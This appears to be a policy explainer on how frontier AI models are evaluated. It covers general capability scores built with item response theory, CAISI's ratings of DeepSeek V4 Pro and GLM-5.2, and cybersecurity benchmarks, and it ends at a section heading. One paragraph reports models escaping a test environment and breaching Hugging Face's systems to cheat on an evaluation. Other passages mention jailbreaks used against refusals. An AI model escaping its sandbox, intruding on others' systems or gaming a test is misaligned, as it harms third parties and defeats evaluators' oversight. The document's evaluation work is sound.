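# Combining general capability scores with domain-specific benchmarks in frontier AI evaluation

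## What are broad capability profiles and domain-specific benchmarks, and what is each for?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Most are large language models, which take in and produce text and can also write and run computer code. The same model may draft a contract, solve a physics problem and find a way into a computer network. Developers, governments and customers rely mainly on benchmarks to learn how well a new model does such things. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so people can compare models that have done the same tasks and been scored the same way.

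A broad capability profile summarises a model's ability across many fields, as one general score or as several scores side by side. A domain-specific suite is a set of benchmarks that tests one field in depth, such as cybersecurity. Both appear in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body. GLM-5.2 is a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 with open weights, meaning anyone can download and run it. CAISI pooled 15 benchmarks from mathematics, science, software engineering and cybersecurity, and found GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025. On cyber tasks alone, the nearest match was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. GLM-5.2 therefore lagged the models it matched by about six months overall and about four months on cyber tasks. The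 difference is modest, but a company choosing an office assistant would use the overall comparison, while a network defender would use the cyber one.

### How evaluators run a benchmark

A language model on its own only produces text. For tasks with many steps, evaluators add a scaffold, which is software that lets the model use tools, such as a command line, and returns the results so that the model can choose its next step. According to the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's government testing body, the best scaffolds in late 2024 raised the average success rate on a software engineering benchmark by almost 40% over a minimal scaffold.

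Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how many tokens a model may process on a task. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that a model reads and writes. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 a budget of one million tokens for a set of hacking puzzles, weighted so that text the model wrote counted for more than text it read. Long exercises need far more, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used a limit of 100 million for an attack on a simulated company network.

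Elicitation is the work evaluators do, through prompts, tools and computing budget, to draw out a model's best performance. Too little of it makes a model look weaker than it is. When CAISI ran its mathematics benchmarks, for example, scores were 5 to 10% lower without a prompt from Z.ai that did little more than specify the answer format. Evaluators can also overdo elicitation by adjusting prompts until they suit the particular questions in the test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends tuning prompts on one part of a benchmark, typically 70 to 80% of the items, and reporting results only from items not used for tuning.

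Benchmarks also become saturated when top models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. In 2026, some observers thought Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were about equal at hacking. One reason, according to *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, was that many of the benchmarks in the first comparisons were already close to saturated. Harder tests then showed a large gap in Mythos Preview's favour. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says a benchmark usually lasts one to three years. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that evaluations meant to stay hard for years now saturate in months.

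Contamination is the presence of test tasks or solutions in a model's training data. Evaluators guard against it by keeping questions private, and private tests can give considerably different results. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on a software benchmark that CAISI wrote and never published, GLM-5.2 scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6. This result is a reason to be more cautious about the public scores, but it does not prove that contamination inflated them. CAISI's benchmark also tests a different kind of work, which is rewriting command-line programs in another programming language, and that could account for some of the difference.

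### What each kind of evidence is for

The International Network, which links the AI testing bodies of ten members including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, advises evaluators to decide why they are testing before they choose a test. Two of the reasons it gives are comparing models' capabilities and assessing the risk that people will misuse a model for cyberattacks, and these call for different evidence.

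Two models can be compared on a benchmark only if both have been run on it, and a benchmark that is too hard or too easy for both won't show which is more capable. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of each problem. The early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was substantially more capable. Two much later OpenAI models, o1 and o3, would both come close to full marks on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. To address this, the paper places models and benchmarks on a single scale, using a method close to item response theory, which examiners use to estimate the ability of candidates and the difficulty of questions together. The method now produces the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI says draws on 41 benchmarks.

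A general score of this kind has three uses. It ranks models that were not tested on the same benchmarks. It also tracks the pace of progress over periods longer than the life of any one benchmark. Ho and colleagues found that the leading models had gained about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Finally, once there is a trend, a model that scores well above it is a warning that progress may be accelerating. Ho and colleagues found in tests that their method could detect a sudden acceleration.

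A single general score leaves out detail. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that no single number cleanly captures what a model can do, and that they chose one for simplicity. Epoch AI likens its index to an IQ test and notes that a highly specialised model may get a low score while being very capable in its own field. The general index also contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, so Epoch AI had to add 34 to produce a separate cyber score. An unremarkable general score is therefore weak evidence that a model is harmless in cybersecurity.

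A domain suite has the narrower purpose of informing a decision about one risk. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released its model Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to make the weights public by July 27, after which nobody could have recalled them. UK AISI and CAISI tested the model's cyber abilities in the interval and published their results on July 23. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the strongest US models. It completed the attack in one attempt out of ten. The two institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access to the network. A general score could not support such a specific finding. But the exercise required an expert-built network and a very large token budget, and it does not show whether Kimi K3 can help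 with chemistry.

Depth is also relative. UK AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes even the institute's automated tests of specific domains as "broad but shallow". The tests give a baseline that the institute uses to decide where human experts should spend their time with the model.

### Capability, product behaviour and harm

Public discussion of test results often confuses three things: what a model can do, what the released product will do with its safeguards on, and what harm results. One can't be inferred from another, just as a car's top speed, its top speed with a limiter fitted, and the number of people it injures have to be measured separately.

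Safeguards are technical measures that developers use to stop users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Some are trained into the model, so that it refuses certain requests. Others are part of the system around the model, such as a filter that blocks dangerous exchanges. When CAISI compared US models with GLM-5.2, it measured the US models' capabilities without system-level safeguards to see the most they could do. It turned those safeguards back on to test what the public would get. The US models' high cyber scores therefore reflect capabilities that ordinary customers cannot fully use. The scores may also be slightly below the models' true maximum, because the models were still trained to refuse some requests.

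GLM-5.2 shows how uneven product behaviour can be. It refused most of CAISI's openly malicious cyber requests, even when CAISI added a public jailbreak, a prompt that people circulate to get around refusals. But it refused none of the ten tasks in which CAISI asked it, without any malicious wording, to build working attacks on known software flaws. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can also remove its safeguards, so its capability result is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker will have.

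More has to happen for a capability to cause harm, and benchmarks measure less of it. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Carter Musheno argues that an impressive skill becomes dangerous only when it weakens a constraint on a particular actor. How much it matters depends on what that actor already has and what obstacles remain. For example, UK AISI found that non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet (the confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9). But writing a protocol is different from carrying it out. A trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory, which Musheno discusses alongside that result, found no significant effect from mid-2025 models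 on whether people completed the multi-stage work, though a trial of that size could miss a modest effect, and models have improved since.

Cyberattacks face fewer physical obstacles because they take place entirely on computers. Even so, the simulated network that Kimi K3 attacked had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a deliberately built route to the end. Evidence from real systems is also hard to interpret. After Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview, Epoch AI counted the serious software flaws on record for 21 organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in credits to the search, and Epoch AI points out that older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding.

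Models can also cause harm outside a product. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in one of its internal cyber evaluations had escaped their test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the evaluation. OpenAI's product safeguards had no bearing on this, and there was no malicious user. A model's abilities are distinct from what it tends to do with them, a distinction researchers had drawn three years earlier.

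### How the two kinds of testing came together

*Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM; Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) set out to bring order to existing collections of benchmarks from many fields. Developers at the time each chose their own tests, so on average a model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's 16 core scenarios, which include question answering and summarising, and some prominent models had no scenario in common. The Stanford team ran 30 models under the same conditions and raised that figure to 96%. They measured accuracy and six other qualities, including fairness and toxicity, and reported the results side by side so that readers could see where a model was accurate but unfair. HELM also included seven targeted evaluations that examined single topics, such as disinformation, in more depth. This combination of broad and targeted evaluation predates the present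 concern with catastrophic risk.

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane et al., 2023) proposed that developers test directly for dangerous capabilities. It listed nine, from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to a model's ability to spread copies of itself, and left out generally useful skills such as browsing the internet, despite their possible relevance. It also proposed separate tests for a model's propensity to cause harm. As a rule of thumb, it suggested treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Developers would use the results to inform decisions about training, release and security, a much larger role than HELM was expected to play.

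Governments took up the idea within months. Britain's UK AISI began testing in November 2023 and studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years. That same month, at the Bletchley summit on AI safety, 11 countries and the leading AI companies agreed to collaborate on safety evaluations, according to UK AISI. Companies meanwhile wrote frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a developer must add safeguards. In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, its first report on applying such frameworks to a single field.

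Institutes and companies now use both kinds of evidence, though the relation between them is still unsettled. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, by Keller, Steed and Bergman, lists among CAISI's open questions how well measures of general problem-solving predict performance on specific tasks, and how well tests before release predict risk afterwards. Evaluators with a limited budget and perhaps a week before release must still decide when a general score is enough, when they need a targeted test, and what they can learn only by combining the two.

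## How are many benchmarks turned into one general capability score?

A simple average of a model's benchmark results works as a general capability score when every model has taken the same tests. Models rarely have, so those that took easier tests can get higher averages without being more capable. For example, a model that scores 88% on school arithmetic is not obviously more capable than one that scores 50% on research mathematics. To account for differences in test difficulty, CAISI and Epoch AI both use ideas from item response theory (IRT).

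### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Psychometricians, who study how to measure mental abilities, developed IRT for human tests. The theory gives every test-taker an ability and every question, or item, a difficulty on the same scale. It assumes that the chance of a correct answer depends on the gap between the two. The ability is a latent capability, which means the analyst can't observe it directly and infers it from the pattern of right and wrong answers. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) explains that IRT can estimate the abilities and the difficulties at the same time, using only a table of which test-takers answered which items correctly.

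CAISI (2026), in its evaluation of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, treated AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the exam questions. It chose the version of IRT with one parameter per task, because that version is simple and predicts results well:

p = σ(θ − δ)

Here p is the probability that a model solves a task, θ (theta) is the model's capability and δ (delta) is the task's difficulty. The symbol σ (sigma) stands for the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where e is about 2.718. This S-shaped curve turns any number into a probability. When a model's capability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. The chance is 73% if capability is one unit above difficulty, 88% if it is two units above, and 27% if it is one unit below.

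The formula is simpler in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The odds equal e^(θ − δ), so one more unit of capability multiplies a model's odds by about 2.7 on every task, regardless of difficulty.

To fit the formula, a computer searches for the values of θ and δ that make the observed results most likely. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves such tasks gets a high capability. These values depend on each other, but they can be estimated together because there are far more results than unknowns. If 35 models each attempt 285 tasks, there are 9,975 results and only 320 values to find.

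### How overlapping tests link models

Suppose model A has taken only an easy benchmark and scored 88%, while model B has taken only a hard one and scored 50%. A third model, C, has taken both and scored 73% on the easy benchmark and 27% on the hard one. For simplicity, treat each benchmark as a single item. C is then one unit above the easy benchmark and one unit below the hard one, so the hard benchmark is two units harder. A is two units above the easy benchmark, so it is level with the hard one, as is B. A and B therefore have the same estimated capability, although they took different benchmarks and their scores are 38 points apart.

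Real data contain many such links, which never agree perfectly, so the computer finds the values that fit them best overall. The accuracy of the comparison depends on these links. If no model had taken both benchmarks, we couldn't determine their relative difficulty. And if the easy benchmark's answers had been in C's training data, its 73% would be too high, the hard benchmark would look harder than it is, and B would be rated too highly.

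*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compared IRT with simple averaging on simulated data. Averages failed when results were sparse and the tests differed widely in difficulty, while IRT recovered the truth. However, the data were generated from an IRT model, which, according to the paper, favours methods that take difficulty into account. The study therefore supports IRT where its assumptions roughly hold, but does not show whether they hold for real benchmarks.

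### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested V4 Pro, an open-weight model, on nine benchmarks in five domains in April 2026 and published the results on May 1. CTF-Archive-Diamond, the only cybersecurity test, has 285 difficult capture-the-flag (CTF) tasks, self-contained security puzzles that a model solves by recovering a hidden string. SWE-Bench Verified is a public software engineering benchmark, and PortBench is CAISI's unpublished program-rewriting test. FrontierScience and GPQA-Diamond contain expert-level science questions. ARC-AGI-2 tests abstract reasoning, and CAISI used a version that only a few outside parties may have seen. The three mathematics benchmarks are sets of competition problems.

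| Domain | Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| Software engineering | SWE-Bench Verified | 74% | 81% | 79% | 73% |
| Software engineering | PortBench | 44% | 78% | 60% | 41% |
| Natural sciences | FrontierScience | 74% | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| Natural sciences | GPQA-Diamond | 90% | 96% | 91% | 87% |
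| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 46% | 79% | 63% | – |
| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 97% | 100% | 92% | 90% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 96% | 95% | 93% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 96% | 99% | 94% | 92% |
| All | IRT-estimated rating | 800 ± 28 | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 |

V4's 32% on the security puzzles is partly a prediction, because CAISI had results for only some of the puzzles and used IRT to estimate the rest. The missing score in the ARC-AGI-2 row is almost certainly GPT-5.4 mini's, since CAISI reports technical problems with that model's run.

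GPT-5.4 mini's missing score in abstract reasoning shows why CAISI did not simply average domain scores. V4 leads by 67% to 65% on the four domains the models share, and the IRT ratings also put it ahead. Averaging all available scores would instead put GPT-5.4 mini ahead by 65% to 63%, because V4's average would include a fifth domain, abstract reasoning, where it did badly.

To estimate how far V4 trails the frontier, CAISI charted a larger set of results, covering 16 benchmarks and 35 models, with trend lines through the leading US and Chinese models. V4's closest match was OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, so its capability lag, the time between the two releases, was about eight months. V4 cost less to run than GPT-5.4 mini, the most cost-competitive US model of similar ability, on five of the seven benchmarks where CAISI compared them. Across the seven, V4 ranged from 53% cheaper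 to 41% more expensive.

### Reading the ratings

The ratings in the last row are the θ values converted to the Elo scale used in chess. NIST (2026), the US standards agency that includes CAISI, states in its summary of the later GLM-5.2 assessment that a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. One unit of θ is therefore about 174 points.

GPT-5.5 is rated 1260 and V4 800, a difference of 460 points, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times V4's. If V4 solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1 and GPT-5.5's are about 14 to 1, so GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93% of the time. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the margin of error on that figure runs from about 92% to 95%. Claude Opus 4.6, rated 999, should solve the same task about 76% of the time. GPT-5.4 mini is rated 51 points below V4, which is within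 their combined margin of error of about 54 points, so the ratings do not clearly separate the two.

The 93% applies to a single task of that difficulty. A whole benchmark also includes tasks that both models solve and tasks that neither solves, which add little to the gap between their average scores. This is why GPT-5.5's lead on the security puzzles, 71% to 32%, is smaller than the calculation might suggest.

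### How the choice and weighting of benchmarks change the answer

On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own technical report, V4 was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. On CAISI's suite, the lag was about eight months. The difference came from tests that DeepSeek had not reported, mainly ARC-AGI-2, PortBench and the security puzzles. A badly configured test is an unlikely explanation, because CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond.

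V4's results on one pair of public and private tests look like those of other models at its level, so they aren't strong evidence that DeepSeek tuned it to well-known public tests. V4 scored 74% on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 44% on the private PortBench, a drop of 30 points. GPT-5.4 mini dropped by 32 points and Opus 4.6 by 19. PortBench seems to be a harder test that separates models more widely. Selective reporting would be enough to explain the two-month figure, whether or not DeepSeek tuned its model.

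CAISI committed to its suite beforehand, so it could not have picked tests after seeing the results, but the ratings still depend on which benchmarks it chose. V4 beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics benchmarks and on FrontierScience, and trailed by a point on GPQA-Diamond. V4 is rated 199 points below Opus 4.6 overall, but a suite of only mathematics and science benchmarks, also fixed in advance, would probably have put it level or slightly ahead.

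Weights matter for the same reason. CAISI weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. Among the nine benchmarks in the table, the one cybersecurity test therefore counts as much as the three mathematics tests together. In a plain average with equal domain weights, GPT-5.5 scores 83.1% and V4 scores 63.1%, a gap of 20 points. If all nine benchmarks counted equally, mathematics would make up a third of the total instead of a fifth, and the gap would shrink to about 14 points. Neither scheme is inherently correct. Weighting domains equally stops a field from dominating merely because it has many tests, but it also gives a domain's only benchmark a fifth of the total weight, whatever its flaws.

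Mathematics narrows the gap because its tests are nearly saturated. GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100% on them and V4 scored 96 or 97%. IRT handles this better than an average does because it accounts for the fact that two models of quite different capability should both solve nearly all easy tasks. In the one-parameter formula, the information a task gives about a model is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving it. This is about 0.03 for a problem that V4 has a 97% chance of solving and 0.25 for one it has an even chance of solving, so the easier problem gives about a ninth as much information about V4. The mathematics tests therefore probably had less influence on the ratings than their one-fifth weight suggests, and the harder tests had more.

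### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index covers more ground and relies more on other people's results. Its code is public, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, and some of the company's safety researchers were co-authors, though Epoch AI owns the index. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

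C is a model's capability, which is the index value, and D is a benchmark's difficulty. The score is the model's result on the whole benchmark, as a fraction between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The benchmark's slope, α (alpha), sets how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Two benchmarks of the same difficulty can have very different slopes. WeirdML, a machine-learning test, and ARC-AGI, a predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 on the index should score 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI. At 150 the order reverses, with 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. A model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, but only about 13 to do so on ARC-AGI. Ho and colleagues interpret the slope as a sign of how much a benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty.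 If they vary widely, models solve them gradually as they improve, so the slope is shallow.

*Position* (2025) points out that with slopes, two models that complete the same tasks and earn the same weighted score may get different ratings, whereas CAISI's version rates them equally. The ratings may differ because slopes take into account whether a model's errors fall on items that separate strong models from weak ones sharply or poorly. A reader who takes "capability" to mean the percentage of right answers will misread a score computed with slopes.

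CAISI fits individual tasks, whereas Epoch AI treats each benchmark as one large item. Ho and colleagues chose this because many evaluators publish only averages, so using averages let them include far more tests. However, it makes the weighting somewhat arbitrary. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would make it count about twice, even though no result had changed. Faulty questions can also distort the capability score because they may keep even a perfect model below 100% on a benchmark. The formula is built for scores that approach 100%, so it treats the shortfall as a lack of capability.

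The scale has no natural zero or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and every difficulty would leave the predicted scores unchanged, as would doubling both and halving the slopes. Ho and colleagues fixed the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to zero and its slope to one, which gave GPT-5 a capability of about 2.65. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

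Epoch AI has also changed how it fits the formula. Ho and colleagues used least squares, which finds the single set of values with the smallest total error. The current Bayesian version starts from a wide range of possible values and calculates how plausible each one is given the scores. Epoch AI reports the average of the plausible values for each model, with an interval that has a 90% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not release dates or the computing power that went into each model. It allows for more noise in some benchmarks than in others, and for less noise when scores are close to 0 or 100%. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included.

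The intervals are wide enough to matter. OpenAI's o3 scores 147.1, with an interval from 145.3 to 148.5. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models (models trained to work through a problem at length before answering) appeared. At that rate, o3's interval spans nearly three months of progress. The two anchor models have no interval because Epoch AI fixed their scores, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

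Putting an index value back into the formula with a benchmark's difficulty and slope gives the expected score on that benchmark, which makes the value easier to interpret. Epoch AI does this for three mathematics benchmarks, and the underlying data from an earlier release show why more than one is needed. The original GPT-4, with an index value of about 126, solved 92% of GSM8K, a set of school-level problems, but only 1% of OTIS Mock AIME, a harder competition set. GPT-5, with a value of 150, solved 87% of OTIS Mock AIME and 25% of FrontierMath.

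Individual models can score far above or below what their index value would suggest. GPT-4.1 mini and the October 2024 update of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were only about one point apart on the index, but they solved 45% and 9% of the competition set, respectively. The index value summarizes many such results, and it is a poor substitute for any one of them when a model has uneven abilities.

### Objections and replies

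One objection is that the size of the index's units depends on the logistic curve, which the analyst chose. Epoch AI describes the index as linear, so that in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But on a benchmark with a slope of one, going from 27% to 50% takes one unit of capability, while going from 73% to 96% takes 2.2 units, although both are gains of 23 percentage points. Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line, cut off at 0 and 100%, which makes the two gains equal. It fitted the data about as well as the curve did, explaining 87% of the variation in scores against 86%, so the benchmark scores don't show which gain is bigger.

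On CAISI's one-parameter scale, a one-point gain multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task. Epoch AI's index lost this property when it added a slope for each benchmark, so one point multiplies the odds by about 1.08 on WeirdML and 1.23 on ARC-AGI. Even CAISI's unit measures only success at benchmark tasks, and nobody knows how that converts into ability at the work those tasks are supposed to represent.

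How much this matters depends on the claim. The finding that V4 is level with GPT-5 depends mainly on the order of the models, which is much the same under any sensible curve. A claim that progress has sped up also depends on the size of the units and the choice of tests. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmarks probably lean towards mathematics and reasoning. If developers began training models for those skills just as new tests of them appeared, the index would climb faster without any broad acceleration. Their method for detecting a sudden acceleration also gave false positives in 38% of simulations without one, so they recommend it only as a prompt for further investigation.

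Some evidence suggests that the index measures more than skill at its own benchmarks. Ho and colleagues compared their capability estimates with time horizons measured by the organisation METR. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. Estimated capability accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of time horizon, compared with a median of 62% for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data. However, METR's tasks are mostly about software, so this is stronger evidence that the index reflects ability at software work than at work in general.

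Sparse data are a second worry. The paper's table has 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, so about four-fifths of it is empty. Difficulty estimates are least certain for the newest benchmarks because few models do well on them yet, and Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those benchmarks are. To test robustness, they dropped benchmarks at random 100 times and refitted the model. The estimated rate of progress was typically 0.54 units a year, against 0.55 with the full set, and the middle 95% of the estimates ran from 0.43 to 0.64. The trend therefore does not depend on a few particular benchmarks, but dropping benchmarks at random cannot reveal a bias that most of them share.

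Selective reporting can also distort the index. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers may publish only their flattering scores, so it runs some tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards. Epoch AI also sees some evidence that makers of open-weight models tune them harder to benchmarks, in which case the index would understate how far these models trail the leading closed ones. To check for such distortions, Ho and colleagues compared models' results on benchmarks that at least one leading developer had reported with their results on benchmarks that none had. Models came out 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance. But this average over many models could hide a large effect for one developer.

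The most technical objection concerns how the scores are estimated. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note that the standard tools were developed for human exams, which have many test-takers and relatively few questions. AI benchmarks have relatively few models and many questions, and the models' abilities may be skewed or bunched together. The team took realistic values from six widely used benchmarks, simulated results under 18,000 sets of conditions, and compared four estimation tools. Classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster ones could produce unreliable rankings when there were few models or their abilities did not follow a normal distribution, the bell curve common in human populations.

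Epoch AI has only 41 items to fit, so it can use one of the slower methods that Jiang and colleagues tested, and it reruns the calculation if the results have not settled. CAISI fits individual tasks with only 35 models, which is closer to the situation Jiang and colleagues warn about. Its one-parameter formula helps because there is less to estimate for each task, but CAISI did not name its fitting method in the May evaluation and promised a fuller account later.

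Plain averages also rest on assumptions, only unstated ones, so none of this is a reason to go back to them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), writing for NIST, argue that explicit statistical models make benchmarking more accurate and reliable, partly because they show which questions are hard and where the variation in results comes from. Evaluators can also refit the same data with a second method and see whether the ranking of AI models changes. GPT-5.5 would very likely stay far ahead of V4, but V4 and GPT-5.4 mini might well swap places because their margins of error already overlap.

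## What do cybersecurity test suites measure?

CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro used one set of security puzzles to represent all of cybersecurity. Attackers do much more than solve puzzles, and may have to find an unreported flaw, turn it into a working attack and then spend days moving through a company's network. Evaluators have built tests for each of these tasks, and models that score about the same on one kind of test can score very differently on another.

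*Patterns for Building Cybersecurity Evals* describes four parts that most of the tests share: an isolated copy of a vulnerable system, some starting information for the model, a set of tools and a grader. The starting information strongly affects the difficulty, because a model that is given a description of a flaw doesn't have to search for it. Graders usually check only the outcome, because an attacker can reach it in more ways than a designer could list.

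### Knowledge questions and security puzzles

The shallowest tests ask questions about security, such as what kind of flaw a few lines of code contain. The model has no computer to work on, and the evaluator compares its answer with an answer key. A correct answer is evidence that the model knows the subject, but only weak evidence that it could find the same flaw among hundreds of thousands of lines of code, or try another approach if its first one failed. According to *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, UK AISI started with "chat-based probing" and moved on to puzzles and then simulated attacks as models improved.

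In a capture-the-flag task, the model receives a deliberately flawed program or an encrypted file, along with tools to work on it, and must recover a hidden string. Because the string can't be recovered without solving the puzzle, submitting it is good evidence that the model found and exploited the weakness, provided the solution wasn't in its training data.

Cybench, one of the best-known sets, has 40 such tasks from four professional-level competitions. Each task comes with a short objective and some files, and in some cases a running server to attack. The grader gives 1 for the right string and 0 for anything else. Cybench measures difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each task, which ranged from 2 minutes to 25 hours. These are winners' times, so an ordinary expert would probably need longer. The first tests covered eight models, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving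 seven of the 40 tasks (17.5%). No model solved a task that had taken the first team more than 11 minutes.

Under all-or-nothing scoring, a near miss counts as a complete failure. Cybench therefore has a second mode that splits each task into smaller questions, such as which file contains the flaw. OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest score in that mode, answering 46.8% of the questions correctly. This mode gives a more detailed result but measures something easier, because the questions also guide the model through the task.

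CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI used for V4, contains 285 difficult challenges from a training platform built at Arizona State University. Its scores are more precise than those from Cybench, which has 40 tasks. For a model that solves half the tasks, the standard error is about 3 percentage points on CTF-Archive-Diamond and about 8 on Cybench, so a real difference of ten points between two models could easily fail to show up in Cybench scores.

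UK AISI sorts its own puzzles into four tiers: technical non-expert, apprentice, practitioner and expert. It equates the apprentice tier with less than a year of experience and the expert tier with, typically, ten years or more. The puzzles cover skills such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its original code). For recent models, UK AISI averages five runs, with up to 2.5 million tokens on the two lower tiers and 50 million on the two upper ones. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of attempts at that level. Each puzzle tests a particular skill in isolation, while a professional has to combine skills, so this result does not make the model equivalent to a person with ten years' experience.

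### UK AISI's cyber time horizon

Four tiers are too coarse to show how fast models are improving, so UK AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate a cyber time horizon. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains the method. The institute first assigned each task the time a human expert would need, timing experts on more than a third of the tasks and using experts' estimates for the rest. It then ran each model on all the tasks and estimated the model's time horizon, the task length at which it would succeed 80% of the time.

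The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes of human working time, and it applies only to tasks similar to those in the suite. Human time plays the role that difficulty plays in item response theory, with the advantage of being a familiar unit. It is an imperfect substitute, however, because models fail at some tasks that people do quickly and find some long human tasks easy.

UK AISI limits every model to 2.5 million tokens per task when it estimates time horizons, so that it can compare results over several years. It acknowledges that the limit understates what current models can do. Its time horizons therefore measure ability at a fixed and fairly low token budget.

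To describe the pace of progress, UK AISI fits an exponential curve to the best models of each period. If the horizon doubles every d months, then after t months it is

H(t) = H₀ × 2^(t/d)

where H₀ is the horizon at the start. In November 2025, the institute estimated that d was 8 months. In February 2026, it put the figure at 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. The first rate multiplies the horizon by 2.8 in a year and the second by 5.9. A horizon of 16 minutes would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and 94 minutes at the second.

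The February estimate does not depend on any single model, since leaving any one out gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. It is also close to the 4.2 months that UK AISI calculates from METR's results on software tasks. This agreement is reassuring, but the two estimates are not fully independent, because programming and hacking are related skills and the two organisations tested many of the same models.

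Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend would suggest, but the suite's tasks were too short to measure how much better. Finding a model's 80% point requires tasks long enough for it to start failing. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth too once UK AISI removed the token limit. With almost no failures on the longest tasks, the upper error bars on both models are very large, and the data are consistent with a horizon of a day or of several weeks. Without the token limit, success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

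UK AISI says it is unclear whether the two models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. Settling the question requires longer tasks rather than more runs on the same ones, and that means paying experts to spend days on each task to produce the human timings.

### Exploit development

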